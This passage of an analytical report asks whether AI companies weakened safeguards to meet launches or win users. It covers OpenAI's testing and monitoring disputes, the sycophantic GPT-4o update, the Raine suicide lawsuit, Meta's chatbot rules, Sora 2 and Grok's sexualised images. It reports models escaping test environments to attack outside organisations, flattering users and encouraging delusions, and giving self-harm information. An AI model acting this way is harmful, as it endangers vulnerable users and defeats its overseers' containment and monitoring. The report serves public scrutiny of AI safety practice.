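Chan blames the fact that companies can choose whether to give outsiders access. This explanation differs from launch pressure, but both could be true. A company with no deadline could still limit outsiders' access to protect its secrets. Because the testers in the Axios article don't say which models or companies they mean, nobody can compare the access they got with what a particular company promised.

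Sam Altman announced on September 12, 2026 that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outsiders more access, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, examine internal records of one serious incident. The two groups described that investigation as "brief".

### Late and missing system cards

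Outsiders who had no access to a model depend on its system card to learn how the company tested it. Several companies have published system cards long after launch, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1.

| Model | Launch | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | August 2024 | About 12 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
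| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 2025 | About 6 weeks |

Each company gave at least a partial explanation. Google described the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and said it had already tested the model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a card because it was not a frontier model. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, although it had not yet published the results.

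A late card doesn't prove that a company skipped tests, because the company can test a model before launch and write up the results afterwards. This seems to have happened with GPT-4o. Its card came three months late, but even critics of the hurried testing agreed that the tests took place before the launch.

The delay still matters, because customers and researchers can't check the company's claims until the card is published. Even then, they can't tell which tests came before the launch unless the company dates them. Google and OpenAI were also among the companies that promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish reports on significant new models. A late report is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that promise, whatever testing the company did.

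Launch pressure is a plausible cause of these delays, since a company can release a model without its model card more easily than without its filters. But a slow legal review or a dispute over what to reveal would cause the same delays, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The emails at OpenAI

Much more direct evidence comes from an email exchange that the New York Times reported on September 29, 2026. Two OpenAI employees warned that the company was not monitoring its newest models well enough during testing to find out how advanced they were or to keep them secure, according to the reprint in Business Standard. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release date.

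Staff had been raising such concerns for months, according to a fuller Chinese-language summary of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). They also asked whether OpenAI's everyday security software had flaws of its own. The two employees said the company ignored each question or acted too slowly. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

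OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. This makes the warnings look prescient, but the emails don't prove that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the breakout and attacks.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He also accepted that it needed to improve its security faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

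The complaint was about how OpenAI monitored and contained its models during testing, not which requests the released models would refuse. An ordinary ChatGPT user would have noticed no difference. The emails therefore support the charge that OpenAI hurried its testing, but not that it sold a model with loosened rules.

The published accounts are weaker evidence that a safeguard got worse. The employees thought the monitoring was inadequate, but the accounts contain no example of an earlier model that OpenAI had monitored better, or of a written rule that it had broken.

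It is also uncertain whether OpenAI would have monitored the models better without a deadline, because it was slow to deal with security problems that had no obvious connection to a launch. In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI at first questioned the firm's methods, and Stuckey wrote disparagingly about the lengths the researchers had gone to. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. The report made no progress until one of the foundation's analysts, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500.

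A company that responds this slowly in general might have neglected monitoring even with months to spare. Joshua Saxe, technology chief of the AI security company Abundant Security, believes OpenAI had grown quickly for four years while focusing more on beating its competitors than on protecting its own systems, which would explain both kinds of failure.

OpenAI staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people cited in a November Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The staff feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain details of OpenAI's technology. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. After meetings with leaders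 and the board, some staff believed that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about these concerns.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls. But the first complaints came before ChatGPT, when the race was much less intense, which suggests that competition can't be the whole explanation.

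OpenAI's response to the incidents gives some idea of what it could have done before them. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that the company also announced on November 2 that outside researchers would join a new push on security. If the August figure is right, OpenAI already had engineers who could do this kind of work but had assigned them to other jobs until then.

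### Three dismissals and a resignation

Around the time the emails became public, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company told CBS News that all three had mishandled sensitive information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers said this was a pretext and that OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders.

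NPR collected their accounts from public posts. Korbak, the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, said that the only reason OpenAI gave for dismissing him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it did not specify what he had done. Balesni said that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and had not managed to get the technical staff to remove that access.

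OpenAI said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problems went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo the company gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators. Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right without knowing what information the three handled and how.

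The three researchers don't allege that OpenAI shortened a test to meet a date, so their dismissal isn't direct evidence of launch pressure. But it may affect how much evidence appears in future. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and outside testers depend on such colleagues to explain what they are looking at. If the warning is correct, a lack of complaints from OpenAI's staff will be a less reliable sign that its testing is adequate.

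David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI and published his reasons in The Atlantic on October 3, was in a better position to judge its launches. He had helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). Robinson praised his colleagues' intelligence and effort, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take enough care. His account describes launch pressure across many releases, but it is weaker evidence for the charge because it doesn't identify a particular test that OpenAI cut.

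A spokesperson replied that OpenAI does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down, and it had called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that week. Some readers distrusted Robinson for other reasons. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, quotes commenters who wanted departing staff to disclose how much company stock they had sold. A few suspected a publicity stunt ahead of OpenAI's stock market listing. Robinson's finances have little bearing on whether he described the launches accurately, though they might explain why he could afford to resign.

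### Is it reasonable to learn from releases?

Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching how people use it and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. If this approach is sound, a short test before release may be sensible, because the company does part of the testing afterward.

In a 2025 statement on safety, which thezvi quotes and criticises in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at all mental work, to arrive in a single leap. On that view, experience with weaker systems would be of little use, and it would make sense to treat them with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019, when it held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of gradually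 more useful systems, so that it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

The best argument for releasing models early is that some failures appear only in real use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gives the examples of self-driving cars and programs that book travel, which have to operate in real conditions before they can learn from their mistakes. A team of 50 testers can't anticipate everything that millions of customers will try. A company that releases often also makes smaller changes each time, so each release should bring fewer surprises. If it waits too long, it may discover a common problem only in a much more capable model, where the problem does more damage.

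OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a related argument for speed, quoted in Willison (2026). He thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI, but adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument is about training new models, and it doesn't justify spending one week on testing instead of four.

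Learning from releases works when the failures are small, the company notices them quickly, and it can repair both the model and the damage. Rude answers from a chatbot meet these conditions, but if a chatbot helps somebody make a weapon, correcting the model afterwards won't undo the harm.

Robinson argued that OpenAI is leaving behind the conditions in which trial and error is safe. He wrote that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He cited Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board and sees a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. If Christiano is right, the company might make a mistake that it has no chance to learn from.

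Robinson pointed to nuclear power stations as an alternative. There, several layers of backup and slow, careful planning prevent one person's error from causing a disaster. He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had not met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or the control of financial risk.

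The comparison with airlines and nuclear operators is less one-sided than it looks, because they also learned much of what they know from accidents, and their engineers understand an aircraft or a reactor far better than anyone understands a large AI model. Robinson partly accepts this, since he also wants a new science of alignment before companies build much stronger systems. His proposal would therefore require a long wait as well as better planning, and companies that fear their rivals will find the wait much harder to accept than the planning.

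Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, had already criticised the 2025 statement for a different reason. According to Fortune (2025), he was concerned that it tilts the company towards releasing a model unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. He also disputed its account of GPT-2. OpenAI had released that model in stages over several months, starting with a small version, and so had learned from the release while being cautious about it.

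Brundage's point about the burden of proof applies to short tests. If a company can launch a model unless it finds proof of danger, a shorter test makes a launch more likely, because testers have less time to find any. If the company instead has to show that the model is safe enough, cutting the test would leave it without the evidence it needs. Iterative deployment is compatible with either rule, but only the second gives managers in a hurry a reason to protect testing time.

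Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues in a post quoted by Axios that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or the company's own tests. He therefore thinks it is outdated to treat public release as the start of the danger, as both sides of this debate do. If he is right, longer testing before launch would give little protection unless the company also contained and monitored the model, as the two OpenAI employees had asked. Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models while they are still in training. This might also weaken launch pressure, since companies have often not yet promised a release date at that stage.

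## Have chatbots and video tools been loosened to attract and keep users?

A chatbot's safeguards can also weaken when no launch is near. Companies test small changes on some users and tend to keep the changes people like. Most people enjoy praise and dislike refusals, so a company may keep a version that flatters more or refuses less even if it is less safe.

### How a flattering version wins

Users' tastes first affect a chatbot during reinforcement learning, when the company scores each answer by combining several signals, such as experts' ratings, safety checks and users' clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. In this invented example, an honest answer gets 90 out of 100 from experts and 60 from users, while a flattering one gets 75 from experts and 85 from users. If users' ratings count for a quarter of the total, the honest answer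 scores higher, by 82.5 to 77.5. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 80 to 75, and training makes the model more flattering.

The company then runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. It compares how the two groups rate the model's answers and how often they come back. This is a poor check on flattery, because a model that has learned to please users will do well when users judge it.

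An A/B test can also miss serious harm to a small share of users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In a test group of 100,000 people, that would be about 70. If a new version raised the number to 88, the difference could be due to chance, but among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users it would mean more than 140,000 extra people. In early 2025, OpenAI was also not yet looking for such signs.

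OpenAI says it cares whether users return because people come back to a useful product. People also come back to a product they have grown dependent on, and a count of daily users can't distinguish the two reasons. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more.

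### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' preferences. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a company divided between pursuing mass popularity and researching more advanced AI. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way were hardly better at science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and the number of daily users jumped. Some staff had warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

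For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and picked a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety tests. A version that staff called HH did best in A/B tests, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily, four employees told the Times. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried out HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH had felt off to them because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

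OpenAI released HH anyway. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company confirmed that some expert testers had found the model slightly off. It said it had launched the model because the users who tried it liked it, and called that decision "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Their account would mean that managers overrode a specific warning, rather than the vague unease that OpenAI's account suggests.

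OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". It enthusiastically encouraged another user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, according to Fortune. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

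OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward for thumbs-up ratings, which helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI promised to add one and to treat personality problems as a reason to stop a launch.

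The withdrawal didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was among "the last couple of" updates Altman acknowledged had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

This is one of the better-supported cases of a company weakening a safeguard to please users. HH fell short of OpenAI's written rules, OpenAI said it launched HH because users liked it, and it could have kept the old version. But nothing in either account suggests that managers wanted an unsafe model. They seem to have mistaken popularity for quality, and they reversed the decision within days. Keeping GG is harder to excuse as an oversight, because OpenAI knew about the flaw by then.

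### From "code orange" to "code red"

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT. GPT-5 flattered people less and pushed back more against delusions, but many users found it cold. The backlash forced OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune, and paying subscribers could choose it again.

That October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared an internal "Code Orange". He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. Four employees with access to the company's messages described the announcement to the Times. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

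The message shows that OpenAI's managers saw the safer model's lack of appeal as a competitive problem, but not that they solved it by removing safeguards. In the same month, OpenAI said that GPT-5 now fell short of the company's mental health guidelines 65% less often. Altman also said the company could now safely relax some restrictions and would offer a personality closer to GPT-4o's, but he denied that the aim was to maximise usage.

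On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and ordered staff to improve ChatGPT faster, delaying other work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google's Gemini 3 had just passed OpenAI's models on LM Arena. Altman's memo called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena, the Journal reported. Using those signals meant relying more on the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. A spokeswoman said the company balanced users' feedback with expert review and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT could be warm without being overly agreeable.

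Executives also overruled some employees who wanted to postpone GPT-5.2, the next model, so they would have more time to improve it. The Journal's account doesn't link their request to safety.

Users' reactions to GPT-5.2 suggest that the code red did not simply loosen ChatGPT. Admirers of GPT-4o complained about the new model's extra guardrails, which checked for signs of health problems and discouraged close attachments (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026, after missing its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports*, 2026), OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. The company gave up little by doing so, however, because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

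### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October, they accuse the company of deliberately loosening its rules on self-harm to keep users talking to ChatGPT. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the amendment changed the alleged fault from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

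OpenAI's written rules did change. The family's lawyers quote them at length, so readers can compare the wording with the lawyers' interpretation.

| Date | OpenAI's rule | The family's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide. |
| May 2024 | Let people feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis contacts. Do not change or quit the conversation. | OpenAI dropped the refusal to increase use. |
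| February 2025 | Self-harm is not on the list of disallowed content, but ChatGPT must not encourage or enable it and should try to prevent imminent harm. | OpenAI weakened the protection again. |

The 2022 rule was narrower than the family claims. Someone who writes that they feel suicidal isn't asking for content that promotes suicide. The 2025 rules still prohibited much of what ChatGPT allegedly did, including giving Raine practical information about methods. If the quoted conversations are accurate, the model's responses violated the rules OpenAI had at the time.

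Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, argues more convincingly that the rules conflicted. ChatGPT had to stay in the conversation and also avoid enabling self-harm, even when continuing to talk might itself do damage. There was a humane reason for the first rule, since a flat "I can't answer that" could leave a desperate person feeling more alone. In September 2025, a group of clinicians proposed that ChatGPT instead respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying it was not human and directing the person to someone they trusted or a crisis line.

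OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages in Raine's conversations as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025), but the conversations continued. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. The complaint also cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one message at a time, but 73.5% in longer conversations.

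The family connects this failure to GPT-4o's single week of testing before launch. They allege that Altman moved up the release, which had been planned for later in 2024, to beat Google, and that he overruled staff who wanted more time. The complaint relies on press reports for its claim that OpenAI cut months of testing. More time might not have helped if, as the family infers, OpenAI tested the model only with single messages, because another month of the same test would probably have produced the same reassuring score.

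Raine's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to a few hundred in April, after the February rule change. His history alone can't show that the rule change caused the increase, because his distress was also growing and OpenAI updated the model in late March. The HH update wasn't a factor, because he died two weeks before its release.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It argued that ChatGPT had urged Raine more than 100 times to seek help and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental permission for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. The first two points concern whether ChatGPT caused his death, not the allegation that OpenAI loosened its rules to increase use.

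### The later lawsuits

Many other people have since sued OpenAI. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, especially to parents. They also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

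Four more private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in San Francisco on the same day, one on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated cases against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that day that it was still an open question for the families whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

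The number of lawsuits is weak evidence that the shared allegations are true. The eight states use the same lawyers and repeat long passages word for word, so their complaints are not eight independent investigations. The cases could still produce new evidence if they force OpenAI to disclose internal records on the rule changes and the testing of GPT-4o.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that set out for staff and contractors which chatbot answers were acceptable. The rules put some limits on sexual language but allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, a permission that Meta later disowned. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

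Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were mistaken and contradicted the company's policies, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Several departments had approved the document, which makes a simple slip less likely. But the document alone doesn't show that Meta's rules had once been stricter, or why anyone wrote the permission.

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta, at the urging of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers in 2024 for being too cautious with chatbot companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If these anonymous accounts are right, Meta relaxed a rule to make its product more appealing. Meta denied to the Journal that Zuckerberg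 had resisted safeguards, and did not comment to Reuters on his instructions.

Internal Meta messages became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. Reuters reported that child-safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots in early 2024. According to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg spoke of choice and avoiding censorship and wanted rules less restrictive than staff had proposed, but he also wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of picking documents selectively. The summary was written at the time, but it records an employee's understanding of Zuckerberg's views. It suggests that both a belief in free choice and a wish for a livelier product may have influenced the rules.

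### The launch of Sora 2

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with a phone app for making and sharing short clips. Its rules for living people were fairly strict, and users had to agree before others could put them in a video. But OpenAI allowed copyrighted characters unless the owner objected. The app quickly filled with clips of famous cartoon characters doing things their owners probably would not have approved.

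Three days after the launch, Altman promised owners more detailed control, closer to the consent rule for living people. He said OpenAI would try to share revenue with the owners. The app also began to refuse many requests for well-known characters.

OpenAI took longer to tighten its rules on likeness. It had allowed videos of historical figures without their families' consent, and users made demeaning clips of Martin Luther King Jr. On October 16 the company paused videos of King at his estate's request and said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could also ask it to block their likenesses. Four days later it announced stronger protections jointly with the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union, because Cranston's voice and likeness had appeared in videos without his permission.

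In Cranston's case, an existing safeguard failed, since OpenAI's rules already required his consent. The copyright rule was deliberate, since OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies about it before the launch and used a stricter rule for living people in the same app. The quick reversal also suggests that OpenAI could have blocked many of the characters from the start.

It is harder to show that OpenAI chose the looser rule for publicity. Familiar characters made the clips more fun to share, and people downloaded the invitation-only app more than a million times in under five days. But many would have downloaded it just to see what the new model could do. Altman described the videos as a kind of interactive fan fiction that excited many rights holders, and said OpenAI expected to make mistakes and correct them quickly.

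This was another example of iterative deployment, but much of the harm fell on the characters' owners. Although OpenAI could change its rules in three days, it had no way to recall the clips that users had already copied to other sites.

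## Did xAI remove restrictions on Grok to make it popular?

xAI has advertised Grok's lack of restrictions since it announced the chatbot in November 2023, whereas OpenAI never advertised ChatGPT's flattery. This makes it easy to show that xAI wanted a permissive product, but showing that it removed existing safeguards to win users is harder.

### How xAI presented Grok

xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) said the chatbot had "a rebellious streak" and would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Musk posted a screenshot in which Grok explained how to make cocaine, and he pointed out that the same information was already on the public web. An article in The Conversation credited the "spicy" answers with helping Grok go viral.

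In August 2024 xAI added an image generator to Grok, using a model from Black Forest Labs. Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world!" Users posted pictures of Donald Trump as Rambo and of Musk taking part in a school shooting. Goldman (2024) wrote in *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot* that the hands-off approach seemed central to the product's appeal. Some of Grok's admirers were reacting to a real mistake by a competitor. Google had paused its own image generator earlier that year because guardrails meant to promote diversity had produced historically inaccurate pictures.

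xAI then gave the looseness names. By February 2025 Grok had an "Unhinged Mode", whose answers the company's own help page described as "objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", as reported by Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. That summer xAI released animated companions, including Ani, a flirtatious character in the style of Japanese cartoons. In August it introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual material, according to TechSpot.

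Grok did have limits. In the 2023 announcement, xAI promised users freedom "subject to the law" and said it would work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Each time Goldman asked the 2024 image generator for a nude picture of Taylor Swift, it produced a clothed one. It also wouldn't show Kamala Harris in handcuffs, though it drew Barack Obama in a coffin.

xAI plainly marketed Grok as having few restrictions. But the marketing alone doesn't show that xAI weakened any safeguards, because a product that was permissive from the start hasn't lost any. Most of the evidence that xAI did weaken them comes from 2025.

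### What changed inside the company

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained some internal documents for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026. The reporters describe a push for popularity that began in spring 2025, when Musk left his US government job and started spending much of his time at xAI's offices. Musk, xAI and X did not answer the newspaper's detailed questions, so there is no company account to compare with the former employees'.

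| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Staff who trained Grok had to agree to work with sexual and violent material. | A copy of the waiver, which two former employees confirmed receiving |
| xAI told its companions to keep users emotionally involved. | Source code from Grok's website, which the Post verified |
| Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. | Two unnamed people |
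| xAI stopped advising staff to skip sexual material. | Three unnamed people on the old advice, two on the change |
| X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers about sexual images of children and celebrities. | Two unnamed people |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. | Two unnamed people |

The instructions for Grok's companions are the best evidence of a motive. One was for Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and be extremely jealous. Another was "if the convo stalls, toss in a fun question". They were meant to prolong conversations, which fits the measure Musk reportedly favoured: how long people spent talking to Grok.

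The waiver is ambiguous. Some staff took it as a sign that xAI would now produce whatever attracted users, but a careful employer would also warn people who teach a model to refuse sexual requests, because they have to look at sexual material too.

The advice to skip such material matters more because of how xAI trains Grok. Its "AI tutors" label the model's outputs, and xAI uses the labels to improve it. If the tutors skip sexual images, the model learns less about making them. According to the Post's sources, xAI had given the advice for this reason and dropped it by summer 2025. If they are right, the company removed a safeguard.

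One person who worked on the image generator said that requests to "undress" someone were common from spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The problem was publicly known by June, when a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views.

X's safety staff also had a technical reason to worry. Social networks usually find child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones. An image newly generated by AI isn't in the database, so the comparison won't flag it. Staff who wanted to raise concerns had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact, which suggests disorganisation as well as indifference.

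xAI's safety team was much smaller than those at OpenAI and other rivals, which had dozens of people, but it did only part of the company's safety work. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A small group of senior staff handled other safety work on the product and the model's behaviour. Three of them announced their departures in early December 2025, weeks before the worst failure.

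The writer Ashley St. Clair told the Post that Musk used to show her messages in which he asked engineers to make Grok "more 'based'" (approving slang for disregarding polite opinion). She had reasons to describe him unfavourably, as she was in a custody dispute with him over their son and had sued xAI over sexualised images of her.

### The flood of images on X

On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* and the newspaper's earlier coverage. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with an instruction to Grok, and Grok's account would publicly post the altered picture. Many users asked Grok to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes.

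Two days later Musk shared two Grok images, one of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many. These figures come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis of posts collected by the company Tweet Binder.

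Musk's posts probably attracted users, but perhaps not as many as the comparison suggests. The editing feature was also new and wasn't available for most of the earlier nine days, so the totals don't show how much of the effect came from the posts and how much from the feature.

The Times, the European research group AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports AI Forensics' findings.

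| | Images examined | Dates | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1–7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, chosen at random | December 29 – January 8 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 – January 1 | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |

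The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand and described the result as conservative. The Center counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Of the 20,000 images, 12,995 met this definition, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

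The Center counted men as well as women, which seems to explain about half of the gap between 41% and 65%. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. If the same was true of the Center's sexualised images, counting only the women would lower its figure from 65% to about 53%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the Center's broader definition, since the chance error in a sample of 20,000 is below one percentage point.

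The Center's estimate that Grok made over 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise, because the sample contained only 101 such images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from pictures adds further uncertainty. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. This doesn't directly contradict the estimate, which includes images of children in underwear or swimwear.

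Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over earlier research on X, so it was hardly neutral. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But the Times did its own count with a stricter method and still found 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

None of the counts measured consent. Some users may have wanted such pictures of themselves, but they were probably a small minority. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of people who called on Grok in a reply were replying to someone else's post, although that figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests.

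### Musk's reasons for loose rules

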